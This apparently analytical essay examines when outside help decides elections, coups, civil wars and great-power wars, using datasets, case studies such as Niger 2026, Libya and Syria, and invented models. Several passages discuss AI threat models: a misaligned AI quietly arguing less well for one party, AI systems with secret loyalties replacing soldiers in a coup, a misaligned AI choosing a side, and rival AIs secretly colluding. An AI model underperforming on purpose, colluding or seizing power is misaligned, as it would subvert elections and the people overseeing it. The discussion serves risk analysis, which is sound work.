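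Better targeting would help by finding voters who are more likely to reply or to change their minds. Because the fractions are multiplied together, doubling the reply rate gains as many votes as doubling the share who switch. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, 7.0 points compared with 5.4. But the AI had an advantage in nearly every group they examined, so better targeting would probably increase it only modestly.

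Openly using AI could also put voters off. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined a campaign contacting them through a person or a chatbot. The paper reports a penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message. But in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was a person or an AI. Disclosure may therefore reduce the number of replies more than it weakens the arguments.

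Campaigns also use AI for work that voters never see. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists used it to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war and to scan social media for changes in public opinion, while many Democrats held back. Nobody knows how many votes this gained. AI that does this work cheaply frees money for the campaign to spend elsewhere, but its contribution is hard to separate from that of the staff who use it.

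If both parties use persuasive AI, much of the advantage cancels out, leaving the difference between their models. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4, moved opinion by 22.4 points and the least persuasive, Grok 4, by 18.8. Among 34,000 people, that 3.6-point gap is about 1,200 changed opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds and controls the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A misaligned AI that served both parties could also tilt a contest by arguing slightly less well for one of them, and neither campaign would easily notice such a small effect.

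## How coups are decided and what outside help changes

Historians can count how many coup attempts succeed, but they rarely know how many soldiers would have had to change sides to reverse the result, so it is hard to tell how close a coup was.

### The record since 1950

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's chief executive. An attempt counts as a success if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By this definition there were 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of them (49.7%) succeeded. Outside Europe, regional success rates varied little, from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia. Europe's rate was 33%, but it had only 12 attempts.

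Coup attempts were most common in the mid-1960s and later became rarer. From 2003 to 2010 there were only 18, and 12 succeeded. This high success rate may be due to chance, because if each attempt had even odds, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about one time in eight.

By the end of 2023, Powell and Thyne's list had grown to 491 coup attempts, 245 of them successful. Noon Post cites a total of 492, including 220 in Africa, where 109 succeeded. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions to the list would come soon.

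Other datasets give different success rates because their definitions of a coup differ. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54%, or 41% if conspiracies count as attempts. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression.

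They checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier datasets and could confirm only 450. They found no evidence that 171 of the others had happened. Another 167, mostly plots and rumours, involved no open attempt to take power, and 153 were attacks by rebels. Some of the earlier datasets listed only successes, and four ended before 1980, too early to show much of the later decline.

Who counts as a plotter also affects the measured success rate. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup but failed to win enough support in the army. A list limited to military coup attempts would omit his. Powell and Thyne argue that such a list would contain too many successes, because civilians often start a coup and the army then decides whether it succeeds.

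In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and found that success depended heavily on the plotters' rank. Attempts by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with about two-fifths for middle-ranking officers and less than a third for the lowest ranks. So although about half of all attempts succeeded, many were uneven contests from the start.

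### Battle, election or coordination game

One explanation treats a coup as a small battle that the stronger force wins. Scholars associate this view with Edward Luttwak, the strategist who wrote *Coup d'État* (1968). If this view is right, outside help matters to the extent that it adds military strength, and a helper needs to know how much stronger one force is than the other.

Another explanation treats a coup as a kind of election among officers. They back the side they prefer, perhaps because of pay, ethnic loyalty or the government's record. The side with more support wins, often with little fighting. If this is right, extra weapons would matter less than officers' reasons for disliking the government.

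Singh thinks most officers care less about who governs than about being on the winning side and avoiding a war within the army. Each tries to guess what the others will do and joins the side that seems likely to win. This makes a coup a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Deciding which side of the road to drive on is another example, since either side is safe if everyone picks the same one.

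Singh based this account on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups, mainly in Ghana. He also studied the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, whose leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They commanded far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, and removed Mikhail Gorbachev from power for three days. But key units would not act against Yeltsin, and the attempt collapsed.

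The Soviet case is easier to explain as an election than as a battle won by the stronger force, because many soldiers sympathised with Yeltsin or did not want to shoot civilians. An officer who refuses an order may dislike the plotters, expect them to lose, or both.

Singh's statistics are weaker evidence for his account than the interviews. He argues that senior officers succeed more often because they can better shape what the rest of the army expects. Critics object that generals also command more troops than sergeants, so the battle account predicts the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what commanders believed during each attempt, which a list of outcomes doesn't show. The interviews do cover beliefs, but they come mostly from one country, and officers who changed sides may make their reasons sound better than they were.

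### How expectations can reverse a result

Suppose an army has ten equally strong units. Two will back the plotters and two will back the president, whatever happens. The commanders of the other six care only about being on the winning side, which will be the side with more units. Each of them thinks every other undecided commander has the same chance, *q*, of joining the coup, independently of the rest.

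If *q* is 49%, the president looks slightly more likely to win, so all six commanders stay loyal and the coup fails by eight units to two. If *q* is 51%, the plotters look slightly more likely to win, so all six commanders join them and the coup succeeds by eight units to two. The two sides' committed forces are the same in both cases, but the two-point change in expectations reverses the result.

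A coup's final margin, unlike an election's, doesn't show how small a change could have reversed the result. This contest ended with eight units against two, but a tiny change beforehand would have produced a rout the other way.

Force still matters, because it affects how confident the undecided commanders need to be before they join the coup. If one of the president's two committed units switches sides, the plotters start with three units against one, and the six commanders will join if *q* is above about 31%, instead of 50%. A helper who caused that switch would be decisive only if *q* was between 31% and 50%, because the coup would fail anyway below that range and succeed anyway above it.

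### Public information

Real commanders don't all hold the same belief. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, models in which each player has slightly different private information about the situation. In many of these games, the government survives if its strength is above a certain threshold and falls if it is below. Modest help is then still decisive only in a close contest, where the government's strength is near the threshold.

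Information that everyone can see has extra influence in a coordination game, because it also tells each player something about what the others believe. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin calculated the size of this effect in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Suppose that a person has one public report and one private report, and both are equally accurate. Someone who wanted only to know the truth would give each report a weight of 50%. If matching other people's choices makes up a share *r* of what the person cares about, the weight on the public report is

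1 / (2 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.8, the public report gets 83% of the weight, five times as much as the private one, even though it is no more accurate. If it is wrong, it misleads everyone in the same direction.

Morris and Shin were not writing about coups, but Chris Edmond (2013) modelled a closer case, in which a government can make itself look stronger than it is to citizens deciding whether to rise against it. In his model, if the number of information sources stays the same and each is precise enough, the government becomes harder to overthrow. Adding more sources usually makes it easier to overthrow, unless the government can manipulate many sources with little more effort than a few.

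Raphael Boleslavsky, Mehdi Shadmehr and Konstantin Sonin (2021) studied how free media affect a ruler who faces both protests and coups. Well-informed citizens may rise up against a bad ruler, but they may also protest to restore a good one after a coup. *When Coups Win*, a 2026 working paper, builds on this research into global games and information control.

These models help explain why small changes in belief can matter so much, but a helper can't use them to estimate the odds of a real coup without knowing what the commanders believe and how much each cares about matching what the others do.

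### Niger in August 2026

On the night of 28–29 August 2026, soldiers in Niamey, Niger's capital, seized Air Base 101 at the international airport and attacked the presidential palace and the state television station. The country's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, had commanded the presidential guard until he took power in a coup in July 2023.

Many of the attackers were young soldiers who had been fighting jihadist groups. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) says the attackers included troops from the south-west, where the army had suffered some of its heaviest losses. One expert interviewed for Cascais and Barry's *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military* (2026) said that most of Niger's soldiers earn less than €150 a month, and another said that troops at the front felt neglected compared with the presidential guard.

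The government asked for help from the Africa Corps, a Russian defence ministry force that had its Niger headquarters at the airport. *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) puts its strength in the country at 200 to 300 people. The mutineers had resisted loyal troops at the base for several hours when the Russians intervened on the ground and from the air. By late Saturday the government was back in control.

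It isn't certain that this was a coup attempt. The defence ministry called it a spontaneous outburst, and the mutineers never made a public statement, according to New Vision's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026). In allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026), the researcher Yvan Guichaoua argues that the choice of targets suggests a coup, because plotters have gone after the same kinds of places for decades. If the soldiers only wanted better treatment, Tiani may never have been close to losing power, in which case nobody's help could have been decisive.

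### Whether the Russian help was decisive

Pape Ibrahima Kane, a governance expert, told Cascais and Barry that without the Russian army, Niger would have had a new government. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a think tank, told Asadu that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent to retake the base, and that nobody knew who was in control until the Russians stepped in. Other analysts thought either side could have won the fight at the base, according to ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026).

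These statements are good evidence that Russian help was decisive in retaking the base, but weaker evidence that it saved the government. The presidential guard repelled the attack on the palace, and Guichaoua thought the attackers there were too weak. The mutineers had also called for reinforcements from outside the capital. According to the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026), these either failed to get through or set out too late. Cascais and Barry conclude that the Russians were probably decisive for the speed of the government's victory, but not the only reason for it.

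Speed may have mattered more than that conclusion suggests. The Egmont Institute notes that the plotters of the 2023 coup won over important figures in the security forces over about 24 hours. In 2026, Guichaoua says, it was unclear throughout the day which side the Republican Guard would take, and many people were waiting to see. If the mutineers had held the base for another day, some of those people might have joined them. In Singh's account, help that ends a coup before the undecided units choose a side can be decisive even if the government was stronger at the start.

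The battle account also fits these facts, because the Russians added firepower where the loyal troops were outnumbered, and the mutineers surrendered. The Niger case therefore doesn't show which account is right.

Invented numbers help clarify the disagreement. Suppose Tiani had a 95% chance of survival with Russian help and would have had a 70% chance without it. The gain in win probability is 25 percentage points. If the help never made matters worse for him, the chance that he owed his survival to it is 25/95, or 26%. The table gives the result for other assumptions about his chance without help.

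| Chance of survival without help | Gain from help | Chance that help was decisive, given survival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 5% |
| 70% | 25 points | 26% |
| 50% | 45 points | 47% |
| 10% | 85 points | 89% |

Kane's statement implies a chance of survival near the bottom of the table. Singh's finding that low-ranking plotters usually fail supports the upper rows, since governments survive more than two-thirds of such attempts. But many of those attempts were probably weaker than this one, in which the plotters held an air base against elite troops for hours. A 50% to 70% chance that the government would have survived without help seems reasonable, which would make the help useful but probably unnecessary.

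That estimate could easily be wrong. The authorities have not said how many soldiers took part or how many people died, according to Capital FM's *Russia says it helped to repel Niger attempted coup*. Guichaoua could not establish who attacked the palace or whether senior officers were involved. Russia has reason to exaggerate its role, and Niger's government has reason to play it down because it came to power promising to restore the country's sovereignty.

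Algeria's help is easier to judge. The four fighter jets it sent arrived after the fighting had ended, so they did not decide the outcome. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Real Coup in Niger Was Algeria's* (2026), sending them still benefited Algeria politically because it showed Tiani that Russia was not his only possible protector.

### Other cases of outside help

Foreign forces also helped a government survive in Benin in December 2025. Soldiers announced on television that they had taken control, but the government was back in charge a day later (allAfrica, *Coup Contagion*). According to The Soufan Center's *Putschists in West Africa* (2025), loyal troops and a Nigerian-led regional force defeated the attempt. In Iran in 1953, outsiders helped the plotters instead. Iranians carried out that coup, but Powell and Thyne think it probably wouldn't have happened without the CIA's influence.

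Cases like these show that outside help can matter, but nobody knows how often it is decisive. Powell and Thyne count a coup with foreign backing only if the foreigners had a supporting role, so they leave out the Tanzanian army's removal of Uganda's ruler Idi Amin in 1979. The Cline Center records whether a foreign government was involved in each coup, but comparing success rates with and without such involvement would be misleading because foreign governments choose whom to help. Their help will look more effective than it is if they prefer plotters who are already likely to win, and less effective if they step in mainly to rescue governments in trouble.

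### Replacing the people a coup needs

Nasr told Asadu that foreign troops can carry out repression more easily than a country's own soldiers because they are less likely to have friends among the people they are fighting. AI could similarly let someone seize power without the support of people who might refuse to help.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who seizes a country needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to use force and officials to run the government. Those people can refuse, and their refusal has protected many countries from coups. If AI systems become able to do their work, a small group could take power without them.

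Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. AI systems might be loyal to a particular leader instead of to the law or an institution. Somebody might give them a loyalty that their other users don't know about. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at military planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

The ten-unit example shows how this differs from helping one side win a close contest. Suppose AI-run units loyal to the president replace two of the six undecided units. The president now has four reliable units and the plotters have two. The four remaining undecided commanders will join the plotters only if each thinks every other undecided commander is more than 79% likely to join. If AI-run units instead replace four of the six undecided units, the president controls six of the ten and wins regardless of what anyone expects.

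In this example, the president could also stay in power illegally without asking any undecided commander for support. Powell and Thyne exclude seizures of power by a sitting chief executive, so their 50% success rate is not evidence about how such an attempt would end.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, but a misaligned AI that did not obey the president could itself decide the outcome. Suppose that one AI system runs all four replacement units and can choose a side. Each side already has two committed units, so whichever side the AI joins has six of the ten. The AI is therefore a pivotal helper, because its side would win with only two of the six human-run units, even if both undecided human commanders opposed it.

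One objection is that people must first agree to put AI in these positions. Armies still depend on human soldiers, and officers or legislators who see the danger could refuse to replace them or could require several people to approve important orders. In that case, the struggle over who controls the AI would come before any coup, and might be close. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that governments could instead replace people gradually for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs or competition with other countries. Each change might seem harmless to the people who approve it.

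Rival groups may also have AI. If the army, the police and the legislature rely on different systems of similar quality, none of them can take control just by having an AI. The result would again depend on the balance of power between them and on which side others expect to win. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving several groups access to advanced AI for this reason. That protection would fail if one system were far better than the others, or if misaligned AIs on different sides secretly cooperated.

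AI systems might refuse to take part in a coup, as human soldiers sometimes do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse and to let outsiders check it for secret loyalties. If this worked, an automated army could be harder to misuse than a human one, since its units would not join a coup just because it seemed likely to succeed. But a flaw in the training could affect every copy of the system at once, whereas human officers rarely all make the same choice.

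A ruler also needs more than an army. Workers can strike, officials can stop collecting taxes, and other countries can impose sanctions or send troops. To remove all these limits, AI would have to replace much of the civilian workforce, which is a larger change than automating some military units. A group that had replaced only the soldiers might therefore take the capital but still need many people's cooperation to govern.

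## When outside help decides a civil war

A coup is usually over within days, but a civil war gives both sides time to find money, weapons and allies. The median civil war that began and ended after 1945 lasted about seven years, while the median war between states lasted less than three months, according to *Civil War Termination* (2013). So help that would win a battle today may lose its effect once the other side finds its own.

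### How civil wars end

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, records how armed conflicts end. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) defines a conflict as active in any year in which it kills at least 25 people in battle, and as ended when a year passes with fewer. In a 2015 briefing paper for IDOS, a German research institute, Kreutz counted 357 civil war endings in 99 countries between 1946 and 2012. One side won in 35% of them. The two sides signed a peace agreement in 12% and agreed only to a ceasefire in 13%. In the other 41%, the fighting stopped or died down without a clear outcome.

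These figures combine government and rebel victories. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009), in *It Takes Two*, counted them separately, treating each pairing of a government and a rebel group as its own case. Their study covered 288 endings, excluding coups and colonial wars. Governments won 22% and rebels won 16%. Another 24% ended in a formal agreement, and 39% ended in low activity or in some other way.

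According to Kreutz, a conflict may end in low activity after a successful military campaign, in which case the ending resembles a victory, or because the rebels have turned to negotiation or started fighting each other. The dataset records the conflict with the Algerian rebel group GIA as ending in low activity in 2003, but the group carried out occasional attacks for two more years, and its remaining members later joined another group that was still fighting. In the IDOS paper, only 31% of unclear endings were followed by ten years without renewed violence, compared with 61% of victories.

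The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) reports that clear victories fell from 49% of conflict endings in the 1970s to 9% in the 2010s, while peace agreements fell from 23% to about 4%. Low-activity endings rose from around 20% to nearly 70% over the same period, according to Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of Endless Wars*. These figures include wars between states, but most of the conflicts are civil wars.

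Outside powers probably caused part of this change. *How Civil Wars End*, by Howard and Stark, argues that negotiated settlements became common in the 1990s because an international order led by the United States made military victory less acceptable. Vision of Humanity attributes the later rise in unresolved wars partly to competition between foreign backers and to the growing number of armed groups in each conflict. If few wars end in victory, outside help can less often decide who wins, although it can still decide who holds a city or province.

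Victories also tend to come early. In the IDOS paper, they came after about six months of fighting, while peace agreements took almost five years on average. Only nine victories ended conflicts that had lasted five years or more. The six-month figure is much lower than the seven-year median partly because Kreutz's list includes small conflicts and violent coup attempts.

### Why a stalemate is not a close contest

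A front line that has not moved for a year suggests that the two sides are evenly matched. A little help might then let one of them win, depending on how the other side responds.

Suppose help gives one side a lead of 10 points in strength, and each point moves the front by 2 kilometres a month. Each month the rival closes a share *r* of the gap by recruiting, changing its tactics or asking its own backers for more. But losing ground also costs the rival taxes and recruits, and some of its soldiers desert. Say that each kilometre lost widens the gap by 0.05 points, which comes to a tenth of the gap each month. As long as *r* is above 0.1, the front moves a total of

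20 / (*r* − 0.1) kilometres

before it stops.

| Share of the gap closed each month | Total distance the front moves |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 km |
| 30% | 100 km |
| 20% | 200 km |
| 10% or less | no limit |

If the rival's capital is 150 kilometres behind the front, the help is enough to win the war when the rival closes 20% of the gap each month, but not when it closes 30%. The war is a close contest only when the rival closes 10% or less, because even a one-point lead would then eventually move the front all the way to the capital. At 50%, a one-point lead moves the front 5 kilometres, which is too little to decide the war.

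The numbers in the table are invented, but they show why a map can mislead, since the front isn't moving in any row before the help arrives.

### Relative strength and the type of war

Few rebel groups are as strong as the government they fight. *It Takes Two* covers 404 pairs of governments and rebel groups in 273 conflicts since 1945. It rates the rebels as equal to the government in about 7% of observations and stronger in about 3%. Each observation covers a year or less of fighting, so long wars count for more than short ones.

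Wars ended sooner when the rebels were stronger relative to the government. At any given time, a war was about three times as likely to end if the rebels were stronger than the government as it was if they were weaker, and about 45% more likely to end if the two sides were evenly matched. Wars lasted longer when rebels controlled territory, with a rate of ending about 38% lower. Compared with weaker rebels, stronger rebels had about 11 times the odds of winning, as opposed to the war continuing, and evenly matched rebels had 3.6 times the odds.

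Access to weapons had one of the largest effects. Wars in which the rebels were very good at obtaining arms ended at more than six times the rate of others, but only 1.5% of the observations involve such rebels, so the true multiple could be anywhere from under 2 to about 26. The results are also somewhat circular, because Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan define fighting capacity partly by whether a group could win major battles, and a group that wins major battles is likely to do well in the war.

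How the two sides fight also matters. In *Does Warfare Matter?* (2014), Balcells and Kalyvas sorted 147 civil wars between 1944 and 2004 into three types. In conventional wars, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along clear front lines. In irregular wars, lightly armed rebels fight a guerrilla war against a regular army. In the third type, both sides are poorly armed, as in Liberia.

| Type of war | Government won | Draw | Rebels won | Average length |
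|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 38% | about 22% | about 40% | 40 months |
| Irregular | 66% | 22% | 11% | 113 months |
| Both sides poorly armed | – | 50% | – | 49 months |

These figures suggest that guerrilla war mainly helps rebels to survive, despite its reputation as the best weapon of the weak. Close contests are most likely in conventional wars, since both sides can win and the fighting moves quickly. Still, a roughly even split between government and rebel victories doesn't show that individual wars were close, just as a 50% success rate doesn't show that individual coups were. Balcells and Kalyvas also found weaker results for outcomes when they repeated the analysis on a second dataset.

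### What foreign support changes

The clearest effect of foreign support is to make wars longer. In Balcells and Kalyvas' main analysis, wars lasted about 70% longer when the government had substantial outside support and more than twice as long when the rebels did, other things being equal.

Outside support had no statistically significant effect on who won, but the analysis covered only 131 wars, and the estimate for rebels is very imprecise. Support multiplied rebels' odds of victory by an estimated 2.3, with a plausible range from 0.7 to nearly 8. In an alternative version of the analysis, the effect was significant. The evidence is therefore consistent with support helping rebels a lot or not at all.

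Their method may also understate the benefit of outside support, because it compares wars of the same type, and support can change a war's type. In Libya in 2011, NATO aircraft and other foreign help allowed the rebels to match the government's forces along a clear front line. If that help turned a guerrilla war into a conventional one, which rebels win far more often, the analysis would count the victory as an effect of the type of war rather than of the help.

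A larger problem, as with coups, is that backers choose which side to help and when. Suppose 100 governments are at war. Fifty are secure and have a 90% chance of survival, and the other 50 are in trouble and have a 30% chance. Foreign powers help only those in trouble and raise their chance to 50%. A researcher would find that 50% of the governments with help survived, compared with 90% of those without it, and might conclude that help is harmful. If foreign powers instead gave the secure governments help that had no effect, it would seem to raise survival from 30% to 90%.

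The prospect of help also affects which wars happen. *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* points out that the expected result influences whether an insurgency breaks out. Rebels who expect foreign weapons may start a war they would otherwise have avoided, and some of them will lose. UCDP publishes a separate dataset on external support, but better records of who sent what cannot by themselves show what would have happened without the support.

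Case studies can get closer to an answer because they show the order of events. Some observers claim that drones or foreign backers decided the wars in Libya, Ethiopia and Syria. Testing those claims requires knowing how the sides compared beforehand, what help arrived, how the other side responded and what changed as a result.

### Libya, 2019–2020

In April 2019 Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the capital and seat of the UN-recognised government. The attack stalled in the suburbs. The United Arab Emirates supported Haftar with Chinese-made drones, and Turkey soon sent the government Bayraktar TB2 drones, but neither side broke through. In the autumn, fighters from the Russian mercenary company Wagner joined Haftar's forces, which began to gain ground.

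Turkey responded with a much larger intervention from around January 2020. It sent officers, air defences, jamming equipment, more drones and several thousand Syrian fighters. By early June the government had driven Haftar's forces out of the Tripoli area.

Turkish help was very probably decisive in that battle, since the government had been losing ground before it arrived. But the drones alone were not enough. The government had flown the same model for months in 2019 without ending the siege, and had lost several. The air defences, jamming equipment and extra fighters were new in 2020, and they made it harder for Haftar's side to use its own drones. Haftar's long supply lines also helped the government, but they had been just as long when he was advancing. Wagner withdrew from the Tripoli front in late May, after the government had captured a major air base, so the withdrawal was at least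 partly a result of the government's success.

The help did not decide the wider war. In May Russia sent fighter and attack aircraft to Libya, and in June Egypt threatened to intervene if the government's forces took the city of Sirte or the air base at Jufra. The advance stopped there, and a ceasefire in October left the country divided. Haftar's backers had taken about five months to respond adequately, which was too late to save his campaign for Tripoli, though he ​was still able to keep Sirte.

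### Ethiopia, 2021–2022

In November 2020, war broke out between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that ruled the northern region of Tigray. A year later, Tigrayan forces had advanced to within about 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa, and the government had declared a state of emergency.

The Ethiopian government obtained armed drones from several countries, including Turkey and Iran, and used them against Tigrayan troops and supply columns. In December 2021 the Tigrayans withdrew to their own region. Their leader, Debretsion Gebremichael, asked the United Nations for a no-fly zone over Tigray and an arms embargo on Ethiopia, which suggests that air attacks were hurting his forces badly. Tigray was under blockade, with no air force and no foreign supplier able to send it drones or enough air defences.

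The retreat also had other causes. The Tigrayans were far from home and depended on a long, exposed road for supplies. They had failed to cut the main road from Addis Ababa to the port of Djibouti. The government had called up large numbers of volunteers, and militias from the Amhara and Afar regions were fighting on its side. These conditions probably made the drones more effective, since an army with short supply lines would have offered fewer easy targets.

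It is less clear that the drones saved the government. To win, the Tigrayans would have had to take and hold the capital, a city of several million people, most of whom opposed them. They might have stopped short of it and demanded a settlement instead. The drones also did not end the war. Fighting resumed in August 2022 after a truce and ended that November, when Tigray's leaders agreed to disarm after a ground offensive by Ethiopian and Eritrean troops. Eritrea's army was also foreign help, and it may have mattered more to the final result than the drones did.

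### Syria, 2024

By late 2024, most of Syria's front lines had barely moved for more than four years. President Bashar al-Assad held the largest cities, and the Arab League had readmitted his government in 2023. Many outsiders thought he had won the war.

On 27 November the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and its allies attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within a few days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, when Assad fled to Russia. Their victory came more than 13 years into the war, a rare exception to the pattern of early victories.

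The rebels used small drones to attack tanks and command posts. Ukraine had reportedly sent them about 150 drones and 20 operators a few weeks earlier, and Turkey had supported some of the rebel groups for years. This help was useful, but there is little reason to think the drones were decisive. A few hundred small drones cannot destroy an army the size of Assad's in 12 days. Many of its soldiers abandoned their positions, often with little fighting.

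The army's condition is a better explanation. Its soldiers earned very little, and Assad announced a 50% pay rise only a week into the offensive. His foreign support had also weakened. Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him, and Russia was using most of its forces in Ukraine. When Assad was losing ground in 2015, Russia sent aircraft and Iran sent more fighters, and together they rescued him, but in 2024 neither sent enough help in time. As in a coup, each soldier who left gave the others more reason to expect defeat.

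So the help Assad didn't receive may have mattered more than the help the rebels did. Even this is uncertain, because Russian aircraft might not have saved an army that would not fight on the ground. In the model above, the government's ability to close a gap had fallen below the critical level some time before November, though nobody could see this from the front line. Many different pushes might then have brought the government down.

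### Drones and AI in Sudan and elsewhere

Armed drones, once a rare advantage, are now common. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, and that 565 different armed groups carried out at least one drone attack in those years. Civil wars with outside intervention have also become more common, increasing by more than 175% since 2010. Most of the countries involved in conflicts abroad were supporting a government against rebels. If governments are usually the stronger side, most of this help makes contests less close. The number of conflicts is growing too. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946.

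In Sudan, the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. Both sides have drones and foreign suppliers. In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in the western region of Darfur, after a siege of about 18 months. Rustad names the RSF's massacre there as a main reason for the year's high death toll.

The RSF then tried to encircle El-Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan. In June 2026 drone strikes there killed at least 23 civilians, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rights Groups Blame RSF Paramilitary for Drone Strikes That Hit Civilians* (2026). Later that month, allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) described almost daily attacks and worsening shortages of fuel, water and bread. The army regained control of the highway to Khartoum in late July, but drones struck El-Obeid again within hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Drone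 Strikes Rock Sudan’s El-Obeid After Army Secures Highway* (2026).

Drones seem to help attackers more when the defenders cannot bring in supplies. El Fasher was cut off and eventually fell, while the army could still reach El-Obeid by road. The comparison is rough, because the RSF was stronger in Darfur and also used hunger and artillery against El Fasher.

Heavy use of drones can be a sign of weakness, and drone attacks can make a town miserable without bringing either side closer to victory. Al-Monitor's *RSF turns to drones, new fronts as Sudan battlefield pressure grows* (2026) interprets that summer's wave of strikes partly as evidence that the RSF had limited supply lines and struggled to mount ground offensives outside its strongholds. The Straits Times' *Sudan's RSF steps up deadly drone attacks on frontline cities* (2026) reports that in September, residents of two frontline cities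 described an apparent new campaign, after several weeks in which the RSF seemed to have reduced its attacks under international pressure.

Not all drones use AI, and human pilots have flown most of those used in civil wars. The best-documented uses of AI to choose targets come from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that the time from finding a target to firing at it has fallen from about a day, for cruise missiles in the 1990s, to as little as five seconds with some autonomous systems. In Gaza, one Israeli system marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants despite a known error rate of 10%, and people spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target. These figures don't show how much the systems changed the course of the fighting. In a guerrilla war, where rebels hide among civilians, a 10% error rate could also drive people to join the other side.

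### How quickly the other side can answer

Outside help has the best chance of deciding a civil war when it arrives faster than the other side can counter it. Turkey's intervention had this advantage around Tripoli for about five months. Ethiopia's drones had it for longer because Tigray could not obtain similar weapons.

AI could help a side act within that interval. A foreign power needs weeks or months to ship weapons and train crews, but it can send better targeting software to every drone unit in a day. The advantage would be brief if the rival got similar software just as quickly, but the rival could not replace lost air defences or trained soldiers so fast. AI help would therefore matter most in a war where the front can move a long way in a few weeks, and least in a guerrilla war, where governments rarely win quickly even with much stronger forces.

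The other favourable condition is an army already close to collapse. A little help can then be enough, but the helper has to find such an army. Unpaid soldiers, rising desertion and distracted allies are warning signs, but Assad's army had shown some of them for years before it fell. An AI with access to an army's payrolls and private messages might recognise the danger earlier than foreign governments did in Syria. It could then tell the rebels when to attack, or warn the government in time to pay its troops.

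## How far a technical edge decides great-power wars

Ethiopia's drones kept their advantage because Tigray could not obtain similar weapons. A great power, meaning one of the strongest states of its time, usually can, because it has its own arms industry, scientists and spies, and it can often give up territory while it catches up. There is little direct evidence on how much a technical edge helps against such a rival, because great powers seldom fight each other.

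### About ten wars in two centuries

By a common count, great powers have fought on opposite sides in about ten wars since 1815. The latest was the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other until 1953.

Suppose historians agreed that a modest technical edge had decided five of ten great-power wars. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 81%. If an edge had decided none of them, the true share could still be as high as 31%. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the wars involved the same countries and the next one will involve different weapons.

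Two wars four years apart show that the effect of a technical edge in one war is a poor guide to its effect in another. In 1866 Prussian soldiers could load their rifles lying down and fire them several times as fast as the Austrians could fire theirs, and Prussia won in seven weeks. In 1870 the French had a better rifle than the Prussians, with about twice the range, but France lost. By then Prussia had better artillery, and it mobilised more men faster.

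### How well measured power predicts results

Researchers get a larger sample by studying militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Their standard measure of relative strength is the capability ratio. To calculate it, they average each country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. They then divide one side's average by the sum of both sides' averages.

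Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting who wins a dispute. They used machine learning to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations score from the same data, and it predicted results better by an order of magnitude.

An invented example shows how the standard ratio can mislead.

| Share of world total | Country A | Country B |
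|---|---|---|
| Population | 20% | 3% |
| Urban population | 10% | 4% |
| Iron and steel | 1% | 12% |
| Energy use | 2% | 10% |
| Soldiers | 12% | 4% |
| Military spending | 3% | 15% |
| Average | 8% | 8% |

These countries are equal by this ratio, although B spends 15 times as much per soldier. A method that can weight the six figures differently and combine them has a better chance of identifying the likely winner.

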